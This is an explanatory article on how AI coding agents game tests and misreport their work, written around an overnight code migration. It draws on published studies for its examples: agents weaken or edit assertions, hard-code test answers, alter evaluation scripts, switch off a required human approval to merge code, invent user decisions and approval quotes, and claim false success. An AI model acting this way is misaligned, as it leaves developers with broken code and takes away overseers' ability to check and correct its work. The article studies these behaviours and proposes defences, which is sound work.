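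The developer's request justifies this repair. It didn't change the tax rate, and the only reason to edit the invoice test was that it failed. Checking that an edit keeps the test as strict isn't enough to show that the edit is acceptable, because changing `toBe(120)` to `toBe(100)` would keep the assertion just as strict but make it wrong.

The simplest safeguard is to compare the test files with their 18:00 versions, which the third command in the migration's completion condition does. But the comparison doesn't distinguish the invoice edit from the error-name edit, so a person or a separate evaluator still has to read the changed lines.

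The comparison also has to cover files outside the `tests/` folder, such as `package.json`, the settings file that defines what `npm test` runs. The migration has to change `package.json` anyway to install the new library, so the file will be on the list of changes even if the agent left the test command alone. Only the changed lines show whether the agent also altered how the tests run.

### Tasks that no honest solution can pass

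*ImpossibleBench*, a 2025 benchmark, measures test tampering with coding tasks that no honest solution can pass, so researchers don't have to judge whether each passing solution is honest, as they normally would. It takes existing tasks and alters their tests to contradict the written specification. If the task is to write a function that recognises prime numbers, for example, the altered test requires the function to reject 7. The agent is told to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain if a test contradicts the specification. Any pass therefore breaks the instructions, so the pass rate measures how often the agent cheats.

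The tests were altered in two ways. The "one-off" version replaces a single expected value with a wrong one. The "conflicting" version adds a second copy of a check with a different expected value, so no correct function can satisfy both. For tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of bug reports from real projects, altered tests were discarded if the original correct fix could still pass them.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks from SWE-bench and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting ones. On one-off tasks from programming contests, where the agent works in a single file, GPT-5 passed 2.9%. These models are several generations old, so the results are now useful mainly as evidence about instructions and access to tests.

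The 76% rate also doesn't show how often GPT-5 cheats in ordinary work, because in these tasks cheating is the only way to pass. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026), a later design, stays closer to ordinary work. It plants shortcuts in existing command-line tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one.

Developers can accidentally create an impossible task, as in the migration's condition. It requires all 200 tests to pass and allows changes only to `tests/setup.js`. If the test that expects `OldLibError` is in another file, the agent can't meet both requirements with a straightforward conversion. It can break the constraint, make the new code imitate the old library's error, or stop and report the conflict. The condition includes instructions for a module the agent cannot move, but none for a test that contradicts the request.

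*ImpossibleBench* suggests that models cheat much less when the prompt gives them an alternative to passing a flawed test. It compared four prompts on the conflicting contest tasks, all of which prohibited changes to the tests in capital letters. The loosest also told the model to pass all tests. The strictest told it to stop if it found a flawed test, explain the flaw, and not shape the code around it. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% with the loosest prompt to 1% with the strictest. For o3, an older OpenAI model, it fell from above 85% to 33%. The wording had less effect on the more realistic SWE-bench tasks. There, a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%.

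For the migration, the developer could add: "If a test contradicts this request, leave it failing, name it and explain the contradiction. The other tests must still pass." An agent could misuse this clause by claiming that an inconvenient test contradicts the request. The developer would find that claim in the agent's report, where it is much easier to check than an edited assertion in one of 200 tests.

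A stronger measure is to make the test files read-only, so the agent can read and run them but not change them. *ImpossibleBench* compared full access, read-only access and hidden tests on the SWE-bench tasks. Read-only access worked well for Claude Opus 4.1, because editing tests was its main way of cheating. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited tests in more than 79% of their successful cheats on the conflicting tasks. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, including special handling of the tested inputs, which read-only access does not prevent. In the migration, the developer would have to let the agent edit `tests/setup.js`, and any test that depends on that file would use the agent's version.

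### Running the checks outside the agent's reach

Machine-learning projects show most directly how agents can alter the code that evaluates them, because these projects often measure success by a single number from a script in the agent's own folder. In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Cohen (2026) gave agents three such projects: predicting credit risk, classifying images and judging the sentiment of sentences. They prompted the agents to improve the score, without suggesting any cheating, and let them edit every file, including the evaluation script.

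Agents changed the evaluation script in half of the runs. The researchers then calculated the score with a clean copy of the script from outside the agent's folder, and no edit affected the score. Median running time rose by 25–31%, partly because of the additional trusted checks. In control runs where the agent changed nothing, the full set of protections added only about 2%.

The 50% rate is weak evidence of how often a current coding agent would tamper with its evaluation script. Atinafu and Cohen tested only two fairly small open models and counted any change to the script as an attempt at tampering. They also split the runs equally between two agent designs, so a rate of exactly 50% for both models would be consistent with one design always editing the script and the other never editing it.

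The result for locking the evaluation is more general because it doesn't depend on the agents' habits. The researchers also ran a scripted attacker that tried both to alter the evaluation and to read the test data during training. Locking the evaluation stopped the alterations, but the attacker still read the test data in every run. Blocking access to the data stopped the attacker from reading it but didn't stop the alterations. Only the two measures together stopped both attacks.

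In ordinary software, the equivalent of locked evaluation code is a fresh copy of the test suite. After the agent stops, a script that it cannot edit creates a clean copy of the 18:00 project in a separate folder or, better, on another machine. The script replaces only the `src/` folder with the agent's version, installs the new library and runs the 200 original tests with their original settings. This copy has the original invoice assertion, so the missing tax causes a failure again.

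The fresh copy leaves out some necessary changes that the agent made outside `src/`. Until the developer reviews the new `tests/setup.js` and copies it over by hand, tests will fail for reasons unrelated to the quality of the migration. The test that expects `OldLibError` will also fail until someone approves the new name. These failures are useful because each one leads to a change that a person should review, but they mean that tests can fail at 07:00 even if the agent didn't cheat.

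Even a fresh copy of the tests has to run the agent's code, and that code can interfere with the check. *BenchShield* (2026) describes a mathematical task in which the grader was properly isolated and rebuilt the project from scratch. The submitted work still received full marks because it contained a setting that switched off a verification step the grader relied on. In another task, the agent found the answer files online and converted them into the required format. The output was correct, so comparing it with the right answer could not have revealed how the agent got it.

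### Code that fits the tests it can see

An agent can also pass intact tests by writing code that fits only their examples, and read-only files and fresh copies do not prevent this. If every tax test uses an amount of 100 and expects 120, a function that always returns 120 passes them all. The usual remedy is held-out tests, which check the same requirements but which the agent cannot see or change. Code written to fit the visible examples will probably fail on new ones.

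*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared held-out tests with two other ways of detecting this kind of cheating, using 154 difficult programming-contest problems. Each agent worked in a folder with the problem, a solution file, some test cases and the script that ran them, and it could edit everything. The researchers held back 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten. After each run, they ran the agent's code on the held-out tests, looked for edits to the test files, and had a judge model read the problem and the final code. A person then reviewed the suspicious cases.

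Clear cheating was rare on the 145 problems with sound tests. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5, wrote answers to specific test cases into its code on 0.7% of them, and Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4, did so on 2.1%. Claude Code also submitted what the researchers call heuristic solutions on 20.7% of the problems. These work for many inputs but don't solve the general problem, for example by searching small cases properly and returning a fixed answer for large ones. The researchers treat them as undesirable but less blatant than hard-coded answers, since an agent that can't solve a problem may submit a heuristic solution as its best effort.

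On the other nine problems, the tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the problem statement. Codex hard-coded answers on four of these and Claude Code on three. Nine problems are too few to rank the agents, but the increase in hard-coding fits *ImpossibleBench*, which found that agents cheat much more when an honest solution cannot pass.

All three detectors made mistakes. Held-out tests raised false alarms when an honest solution missed one unusual case, and they passed three of Claude Code's heuristic solutions because the held-out cases were too similar to the visible ones. The search for edited files flagged Google's Gemini CLI for deleting test files after its solutions had passed, but the solutions were correct and the agent was probably tidying up. The judge model, GPT-5, did best. On the problems with sound tests, it missed no known case and raised one false alarm. But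 the comparison included only 12 confirmed cases, and nobody reviewed every solution that the detectors had passed, so some misses may have gone unnoticed.

Gabor and colleagues also found hard-coded answers in solutions that still failed the visible tests. A developer who looks for tampering only when the tests pass would miss them.

Held-out tests have another drawback if they replace the visible ones. When *ImpossibleBench* hid the tests completely, cheating fell to almost zero, but the agents also did worse on the ordinary versions of the tasks. Developers can avoid much of this loss by letting the agent work with some tests and holding others back for the completion check. The agent's results on the two sets can then differ, and the gap tends to widen as tasks get larger.

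Even tests the agent has never seen can only catch faults in what they cover. In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-examined 4,487 solutions by recent models that had passed the official tests of five coding benchmarks. For each solution, a model listed the requirements in the task description, looked for gaps and wrote new tests to expose them. The researchers kept a new test only if the benchmark's reference solution passed it. A second model then rejected tests that demanded more than the description did.

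Of the solutions that had passed, 34.4% failed at least one of the new tests. That share ranged from 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that developers had screened, to 53.6% on a small set of very long tasks. Counting these solutions as failures lowered the overall success rate from 50.6% to 33.2%. Many of the failures were probably oversights, but one looked more deliberate. The official test checked only that a compressed file was smaller than a baseline, and the agent's code cut off the end of the data to make the file smaller, which left it unreadable.

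A developer could ask another model to write extra tests before the run, but many of those tests will be wrong. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had a model write tests to block known bad solutions and found that 61.9% of the tests also failed on the correct solution. A new test therefore needs to be tried on code known to work. A new feature usually has no such code, but a migration has the old version. The 18:00 service calculates tax correctly, so a new tax test that fails on it is probably faulty.

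How reliable a test suite is also depends on the model writing the patches. Rajan asked models to find patches that passed the tests of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks but behaved differently from the correct fix. Claude Sonnet 4 found such patches for 22.4% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer model, found them for 57.8% on average. Both models were told to look for weaknesses, so these are not rates for normal work, but they suggest that a suite that was adequate for an older agent may need more tests for a newer one.

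### Tests that agents write for themselves

Agents often add tests during a run, and a morning report may mention them as further evidence. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, studied how six models used such tests on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 74.4% of the tasks and wrote at least one new test in 83.0%, while GPT-5.2 solved 71.8% and wrote tests in 0.6%. A task counted as solved if the agent's solution passed the benchmark's own tests.

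Models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also changed the prompt while keeping the model the same. When told to write tests, GPT-5.2 did so in 322 tasks where it had previously written none. It still solved the same number of the 500 tasks, solving 27 it had failed before but failing 27 it had solved. Two other models solved 9 and 13 fewer tasks when told not to write tests, though neither drop was statistically clear. The instruction also made their runs considerably cheaper.

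The content of the tests helps explain this. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote tests for a task it went on to solve, they contained on average 25 lines that printed a value and about 5 assertions. Printing a value can help the agent understand a bug, but it can't make the test fail. Some of the assertions in the study checked only that a result existed or had the right type, as the weakened invoice test did.

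Agent-written tests can mislead without any tampering, because the agent writes them from its own understanding of the task. If it wrongly believes that the new library adds tax later, it may convert the invoice function to return 100 and then write a test that expects 100. The test passes even though both are wrong. A total of 200 passing tests could also include only 190 of the original tests and ten new ones, so the report should give separate results for the tests that existed at 18:00.

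As a partial check, the developer can run the new tests on the 18:00 code. If the agent fixed a bug, its new test should fail on the old code and pass on the new. The Qwen Team applies this rule to the tests it uses in training. In a migration, behaviour should stay the same, so a new test should normally pass on both. The test that expects a total of 100 would fail on the old service. For a new feature, a failure on the old code shows only that the test responds to the change, and someone still has to decide whether its expected value is right.

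### How often current models cheat

The security startup Gray Swan began publishing a comparison of newer models in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* includes a reward-hacking benchmark that tests 20 models on ordinary tasks and reports the share of runs in which each one cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives Gray Swan's figures for other models, including 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

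The scores of Google's two models are almost as far apart as the best and worst in the comparison, so the developer's name is a poor guide to how a model will score. A user who lets a cheaper model handle part of the night's work should look up that model's score too. Small differences among the best scores mean less. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Gray Swan repeats each variant of a scenario five times, so a score of 0.8% probably represents only a few runs.

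Gray Swan's definition of cheating goes beyond test tampering to include interfering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one example from Faisal's account, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

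These scores don't transfer easily to other work. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts on an early version of one set of tasks, according to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). User reports are even harder to turn into a rate. Reward Hacking in the Wild's public collection of complaints about agents, *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, has 3,607 incidents, and its automatic classifier labels only 45 as test tampering. Users can report only what they notice, and they are much more likely to miss a weakened assertion than a deleted database.

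Training can reduce cheating, though its effect is hard to measure. The Qwen Team penalised Qwen-Turbo during training whenever a monitoring program detected a suspicious shortcut, such as looking up the published fix. On three benchmarks, the model passed the tests using such shortcuts in 28.57% of its attempts without this training and 0.56% with it. The same program counted the shortcuts for these figures, so the model could have learned some that the program doesn't recognise. But the share of attempts that passed with no detected shortcut rose from 40.22% to 60.53%, which suggests that at least part of the improvement was real.

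Current models can still cheat at high rates, depending on the wording of the task and the agent's surroundings. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) tested groups of agents from six leading models. When Vaid told the agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any work by others. An agent whose only stated goal is "all tests pass" gets much the same message.

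Cheating then spread through the shared record of the group's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, and 34% still did when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw. If several helper agents divide up the 40 modules, a special case for the tests in module 3 could turn up in other modules by morning. A reviewer who finds one during the night should remove it from the code and the shared notes instead of only marking it as rejected. The helpers that have already seen it also need replacing with new sessions, because in Vaid's experiments 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not.

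## Reports that claim more than was done

Suppose the agent doesn't change any of the 200 tests, and three of them fail. At 08:00 the developer learns about the failures only if the report includes them or the developer checks more than the report. The model writes the report as ordinary text at the end of the run, and the harness doesn't usually compare it with the exit codes and tool outputs earlier in the transcript.

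A false success is a claim that a task is complete when the state of the system shows that it is not. The user knows that work remains after a crash or a refusal, but has no reason to check after a false success. A billing module that omits tax can therefore stay in use until a customer complains about an invoice.

### Four ways a test result can be wrong

The sentence "All 200 tests pass" could be unreliable for four reasons, which leave different evidence behind.

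| Case | What happened during the night | What the transcript shows |
|---|---|---|
| Invented result | The agent never ran the tests but reported a count | No test command, and no source for the number |
| Omitted error | The last run printed "197 passed, 3 failed" | A failure that the report leaves out |
| Certainty without a check | The tests passed at 02:00 and the agent edited code until 05:00 | A real check, but older or narrower than the report implies |
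| Honest mistake | The test program loaded a stored copy of the old code and printed "200 passed" | The right command, with output that supports the claim |

Comparing an agent's report with the transcript catches different problems from comparing it with the system itself. An honest mistake can look the same in the transcript as a correct report, so exposing it may require checking the system. The transcript can reveal that an agent reported passing tests it never ran, even if the agent was right by luck and the work is fine.

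Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, gives examples of such reports from the company's own work. A system card is a developer's account of its tests of a new model. In one session, an employee asked Claude to watch a new software release for errors. Claude reported that there were none, but it had searched for only one error name while about 77,000 errors accumulated under another. In a second session, Claude rebuilt a revenue report, ran several checks without running the report itself, and called the result "verified end-to-end". The report failed as soon as the user ran it.

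Claude invented results less often. While looking for bugs in a feature that stores passwords, it opened a session to test whether two identically named entries could be confused, did nothing in it, and then reported the confusion as a finding. Anthropic examined 886 everyday uses of a nearly final version of the model and found 41 cases of stating an unverified guess as fact, 16 of reporting work as done or verified when it wasn't, and 3 of inventing details. Claude itself picked out and grouped these cases, under instructions to look for clear problems, so the counts are rough and may well be low.

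The same card describes a milder case that would be easy to miss in a morning report. Claude presented a code change as "verified by tonight's run". The run had succeeded, but Claude had edited the code afterwards. The words "after the last edit" in the migration's completion condition guard against this.

### Why a false report need not be a lie

A false report shows that the agent's account doesn't match the state of the work. Showing intent to deceive would also require evidence that the agent had the correct information and set out to hide it. Several ordinary processes produce false reports without such intent. Compaction can drop the line saying that three tests failed. A main agent can repeat a helper agent's error, as Claude did during the release incident when it blamed the release for an alert that had fired about three and a half minutes before the release. Training may also contribute,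 if models learn from many examples of work ending with a confident summary.

An agent's own reasoning is the best evidence in a transcript that it knew its report was false. If the agent writes there that it could not run the tests and then tells the user that they pass, a misunderstanding is unlikely. The evidence would be stronger if the agent also deleted the log of the failed run.

Researchers can sometimes check a report against the model's internal activity as well. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes a chat in which an early version of the model could not run code. It wrote two strategies for the computer opponent in a browser game and told the user that the second "wins decisively" in its runs. Anthropic applied a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. According to the descriptions at those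 words, the model had never run the simulation and was making up an experiment.

That suggests the model had some internal record that the result was invented. It is weaker evidence that the model planned to mislead, and in the June card Anthropic warned against treating such descriptions as reliable accounts of what a model is thinking. For the developer, the invoice is wrong whether or not the model meant to deceive. Intent matters more for deciding how far to trust the rest of the record, because an agent trying to hide a failure has a reason to alter the logs too.

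### Claims compared with a database

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured false success on two benchmarks that record the true outcome independently of what the agent says. The larger set comes from tau2-bench, which simulates customer service. A model plays the customer, and the agent answers and uses tools to change bookings or issue refunds. A program then compares the final database with the one a correct solution would have produced.

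Advani took 9,876 recorded runs by eight models from the benchmark's public leaderboard and sorted the 1,730 failed runs by checking the agent's closing message against two lists of word patterns. Phrases such as "successfully" or "has been" counted as a claim of success, and "I cannot" or a transfer to a human counted as an honest failure. Messages that matched both lists or neither counted as ambiguous. A person labelled 200 of the clear cases and agreed with the patterns on 91.5%.

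False success made up 45% of the failures in the airline tasks and 47–48% in the retail tasks. About one in ten of all runs in each group ended in false success. A user who reads a claim of success needs to know how often such claims are false. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, about 11 or 12 of every 100 claims in these tasks were false.

In the telecom tasks, the share of failures was only 3%. The simulated customer there could check the system's state independently, so an agent that wrongly announced a repair might hear that the problem was still there. This explanation is plausible, but Advani does not treat it as proven. Only one group of tasks was of this kind, it had 15 false successes, and it differed from the other two groups in other ways. An overnight migration is closer to the airline and retail tasks, since nobody tries the new service until morning.

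The share of failures that were false successes also varied widely by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, with the two Claude models at around 30–35%. Qwen3-Max-Thinking reasons at length before it answers, but in its failed runs it used that reasoning to explain why the action should have worked, without checking whether it had. All eight models date from late 2025 or early 2026, so the rates describe models that are now several releases old.

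The second benchmark, AppWorld, sets tasks in simulated personal apps, such as sending a payment or ordering from a shop. When the agent finishes, it records "success" or "fail" in a database rather than writing a closing message, and separate tests check what it changed. Advani found that the agent had recorded "success" in 1,425 (75.8%) of the 1,879 failed runs with an explicit status.

That figure is weak evidence about current agents because the models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeekCoder) all date from 2024 or earlier and failed often. Advani's counts imply that the agents in these runs wrote "success" 2,014 times, so about seven in ten of their claims were false. Advani also had to leave out two of the four agent designs because they wrote "success" whenever they finished, whatever the outcome.

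The pattern of false success in AppWorld is more likely to still hold than the overall rate. Agents falsely claimed success in 88.2% of their failures on the easiest tasks and 70.1% on the hardest. On easy tasks, agents that falsely claimed success made an average of 23 calls to the apps, compared with 37 for those that admitted failure. The first group tended to read information, change nothing and declare the task complete. In a migration, the simplest modules may therefore be worth checking too, because an agent can open a file, decide that it needs no change and count it as moved.

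### Confident wording and the judges

Advani had five judge models decide whether the agent had succeeded in about 300 of the customer-service runs. Each judge read the runs under five sets of instructions, including a checklist and a version with the agent's own messages removed. The best score was an AUROC of 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. Giving the judges the benchmark's full description of the correct actions did not raise the best score.

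Confident wording seems to be part of the reason. Advani also compared the judges' scores for false successes with their scores for honest failures. The task was incomplete in both groups, so a judge that detected this would rate them about equally suspicious and get an AUROC near 0.5. The judges' AUROCs were between 0.18 and 0.30, so they usually rated the agents that admitted failing as more suspicious. Wording can't be the whole explanation, though, because hiding the closing message from the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, raised its AUROC for telling false successes from real ones only from 0.58 to 0.64.

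Advani got better results than the judges with much simpler classifiers, which count words and pairs of words in the text of a run. On tasks outside their training data, the classifiers reached an AUROC of about 0.83. A company that reviewed the 10% of its runs that the classifier ranked most suspicious would find 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% if it used the best judge to choose the runs. Half of the runs flagged by the classifier would be false alarms.

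Advani's classifier did almost as well when trained without the closing messages. This matters because Advani also used those messages to label the false successes, so a classifier trained on them could have learned little more than the labelling rule. A more practical limit is that the vocabulary doesn't carry over to new settings. A classifier trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse, scored below 0.70, and the simplest version needed 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting to get back to around 0.8. A business that handles thousands of similar refund requests could collect these, but a developer with one migration could not and would do better to inspect the code.

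The customer-service results are better evidence that judges miss false success than the AppWorld results, even though the gap is larger on AppWorld, where the classifier scored 0.95 and the best judge 0.54. Every run in the AppWorld comparison had failed. The classifier learned to tell agents that wrote "success" from agents that wrote "fail", which anyone could see by reading the status. Advani asked the judges whether the task was complete, so a perfect judge would have answered "no" each time and scored 0.5.

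Even those results come from old judges, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5. None could query the database, which greatly limited what they could find out. Advani recommends using the word-counting classifiers only to choose which runs to review, and checking the system's state directly where mistakes would have serious consequences.

### Claims compared with the transcript

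Ordinary coding sessions seldom have a database that can be checked to see whether the job is done, so Transluce, a non-profit research lab, compared what agents told their users with the evidence in the transcript. Its 2026 study covered 8,600 real sessions, some from a public collection called SWE-chat and some from the lab's own work.

Transluce defined overselling as telling the user something that makes the work seem better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the evidence supports. The judge, Claude Opus 5, followed a written procedure to list the agent's claims about the work, including those in checklists and in the notes attached to code changes. For each claim, it looked for the evidence the agent had at the time, such as command output, exit codes and its own reasoning. A claim counted as overselling if that evidence contradicted it, or if the agent said something worked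 without having tried it.

The procedure excluded claims that the agent could not reasonably have known were wrong, and claims where it had disclosed the specific gap. Suppose the migration report says that all 40 modules have moved, all 200 tests pass and the service is ready to use. The transcript contains a search for the old library's name that found nothing, which supports the first claim. The last test run was at 02:00 and the last edit at 05:00, so the test run does not support the second claim. Adding "let me know if you notice any problems" would not excuse that claim, but adding "I changed modules 31 and 32 after the last test run and have not rerun the tests" would, because the developer would then know what to run.

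If an agent announced that everything worked and admitted three messages later that one part did not, the first message still counted as a false claim. That rule is strict for a conversation in which the user is present, but it suits an overnight run better, since other agents or scripts may act on the claim before any correction arrives.

Transluce called a case severe if it had serious consequences, such as putting untested code into a live service, or if the agent's conduct was flagrant. Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions. In 1.9%, the agent severely weakened a test, review or other check on its own work without permission. Transluce had refined the instructions by having GPT-5.6 Sol argue against the severe findings and by reading the disputed cases, so these figures probably include fewer false positives than a model's initial judgments would.

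In the clearest case of invention, a user started a planning process in which the agent was supposed to ask questions and record the answers for other agents to follow. The question tool was broken and returned an empty answer sixteen times. Each time, the agent recorded a specific choice as the user's. It saved these choices in the project as settled decisions and summarized them for the user, who had never seen a question and asked where the answers had come from.

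An empty answer, unlike an unclear one, can't be honestly misread. The damage was small because the user noticed and the agent's file was easy to undo. In an unattended run, the helpers would have started building from those sixteen decisions. Anthropic found a related case while monitoring its own use of Fable 5.1. A deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model supplied a quotation that the user had never written. Anthropic says this and similar ways of getting around restrictions occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the responses it monitored.

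A report can also mislead by omission, even if everything in it is true. In another of Transluce's cases, an agent told the user that the automated checks had passed and that it was merging the change, but not that the project also required a person's approval. The agent switched that requirement off, merged the code and switched the requirement back on. The new code then went live automatically. Someone who later looked only at the project's settings would not have seen that the requirement had been switched off.

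Agents in the study often excused a skipped or failing test by saying that the fault was there before they started or that the test concerned unrelated files, but they seldom checked whether this was true. A report on the migration could easily make such a claim. The developer can check it by running the same tests on the 18:00 version, and if they pass there, the fault is new.

The rates are less general than they look. One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of weakened review, possibly because that user's projects had unusually detailed review rules for an agent to break. Many other sessions had no review to weaken. Each model also appeared in a different, non-random set of sessions, so the study can't show which model oversells least.

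Omissions were harder to find than false statements, because the judge has to read the entire transcript to detect that an agent never ran a required review. Transluce chose not to measure laziness, partly for this reason, though its researchers saw many cases where an agent could easily have done more to check its claims. They also counted a case as severe only when the transcript alone could prove it. The true rate of misleading reports could therefore be well above 1.8%, particularly if it includes minor ones.

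The study's 1.8% and Advani's figures are compatible because they count different things. About 6% of all Advani's customer-service runs were false successes, but this includes honest mistakes, which Transluce would not call severe. Transluce counted unfounded claims that may have turned out to be true.

### Summaries of failed coding sessions

Anthropic has tested more directly whether a model admits that its work failed. For the June system card, the company took transcripts of coding sessions with clear failures, such as failing tests or missing features. It put each transcript into a model's context as if the model had done the work, then asked for a summary. Some requests were neutral, and others congratulated the model on a great job. A summary counted as dishonest if the model did not mention the failures unprompted.

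Anthropic reports that earlier Claude models gave dishonest summaries more than half the time. Mythos 5 did much better, though slightly worse than Claude Opus 4.8. Digital Applied (2026), an outside account of the card, reports rates of 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8. These figures are consistent with the card's wording.

The improvement is large, but neither the old rate nor the new one applies directly to an overnight run. Anthropic chose transcripts in which the original model had gone on to mislead the user. That makes the test harder than ordinary use, so Sonnet 4.6 would have misled users in fewer than 65% of normal sessions. Other features make the test easier, such as transcripts shorter than those in which Anthropic had seen similar failures in practice. The company says that its tests of this kind are relatively simple and predict less well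 how models behave with very long contexts, where it expects the most trouble.

The model being tested was also summarising code it had not written, and Khullar and colleagues found much less leniency in that situation. A model summarising its own ten hours of work could be less candid than the 4.6% suggests, though no published result shows how much less.

A model can also mention a problem but make it sound unimportant. In a related test, Anthropic planted flaws in data or in the code that analysed it. One program treated missing ages as zero, which lowered the average. Opus 4.8 corrected the program and explained the change. Mythos 5 noticed the zeros and said they distorted the result, but described them as an existing convention and kept them. Its report was honest, but a developer skimming it at 08:00 might not realise the average was wrong.

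The September card uses different measures. Anthropic searched the model's training sessions for final reports that contradicted what the model had done, counting only clear-cut cases. On a shared set of training tasks, the rate was 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.46% for Sonnet 4.6. Rates for more recent models ranged from 0.16% to 0.30%, with Mythos 5.1 at 0.18%. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, Mythos 5.1 was also less likely than earlier models to falsely claim it had finished a task. Anthropic notes that these simulations include few very long sessions.

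These results suggest that Claude models now contradict the facts less often in their reports. Omissions of inconvenient facts have not declined in the same way. In another test, Anthropic left the solution to a coding task in the project folder, for example in an earlier change that someone had reversed. Mythos 5.1 used the leaked solution without telling the user 70.1% of the time. Opus 5 did so more often, and Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 somewhat less, though the samples were too small to establish that those two differed from Mythos 5.1. The copied code may work, so a report that says it works would be true, but the user wouldn't learn that the agent had copied it. In a similar test, however, Claude models nearly always admitted having seen leaked information when asked in a follow-up message.

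The 0.18% and the 70.1% come from different kinds of task, so their ratio means little. But they show why a falling rate of false statements offers limited reassurance to someone who reads only the report. The classifier detects false statements by comparing sentences in the report with the record, so it misses awkward facts that the agent leaves out.

In coding, a reader can compare the report with exit codes and test counts. Research often has no equivalent, because the same agent may design the experiment, choose the measure and interpret the result. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that agents in its test of automated AI research overstated their results in their write-ups. If an experiment did take place, confirming that it was run would not catch this kind of exaggeration. The reader would have to check whether the numbers support the conclusion.

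## What changes as runs get longer

Most of the experiments described so far used short tasks, such as one patch or one customer's request. A ten-hour run gives an agent more chances to make the same mistakes. It may also make each mistake more likely, or make the agent's own check worse at catching them. A developer could split the migration into ten short sessions, which would help if the error rate rises during a session but would leave about as many errors as one long session if length only adds chances.

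### One hundred steps at 99%

If every step of a job succeeds with a probability of 99%, independently of the others, 100 steps all succeed about 37% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, also use this arithmetic in reverse, to find how long a run can be before its chance of being flawless drops to a chosen level:

```
P(all t steps succeed) = p^t
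longest run with success rate s = ln(s) / ln(p)
```

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of a flawless run falls to one half after about 69 steps. At 99.9%, the chance doesn't fall that far until about 693 steps. A gain of less than one percentage point on a test of single steps therefore allows a run ten times as long with the same chance of finishing without an error.

The same arithmetic makes a completion check less reliable as runs get longer, even if the check stays the same and the agent makes only ordinary errors. Suppose, for illustration, that each step has a 1% chance of introducing an error and that the final check has a 90% chance of catching each one. After 10 steps, about 1% of the runs that pass the check contain an error. After 100 steps, about 10% do.

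The formula assumes that the error rate is constant, errors are independent and the agent never corrects them. Real agents correct many of their errors. When a conversion doesn't compile, the agent sees the error message and usually fixes the code. If it fixes nine in ten of its mistakes, a 99% success rate per step becomes 99.9%, and a 100-step run succeeds about 90% of the time.

Agents also build on errors they haven't noticed. Suppose at 18:30 the agent writes a shared function for calling the new library, and the function rounds tax incorrectly. If all 40 modules use it, they will all be faulty, and each new module that agrees with the others will make the function look more trustworthy.

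Failures also depend heavily on the job. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 attempted tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. It succeeded in every attempt on about a third of the tasks and failed in every attempt on another third. Random slips at each step would not produce this pattern, so a job that fails tonight may fail in the same way tomorrow.

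### Whether errors lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate rises during a session. They gave models a list of five-letter words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The models had all the facts and the complete plan, so they could make mistakes only in carrying out the plan. Qwen3-32B, answering without reasoning first, was almost perfect on the first turn. Within 15 turns, fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors, and its accuracy on individual turns was falling too.

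To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Larger models largely overcame the effect of length, but not the effect of earlier errors, which the researchers call self-conditioning. Asking models to verify their answers didn't fully solve self-conditioning. Removing the earlier history reduced it, which supports splitting long jobs into new sessions.

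Self-conditioning had little effect on models that reason before answering. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 stayed accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. In a related test that supplied all the words in a single turn, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. Current coding agents also reason, so self-conditioning is probably a smaller problem for them than the early results suggest.

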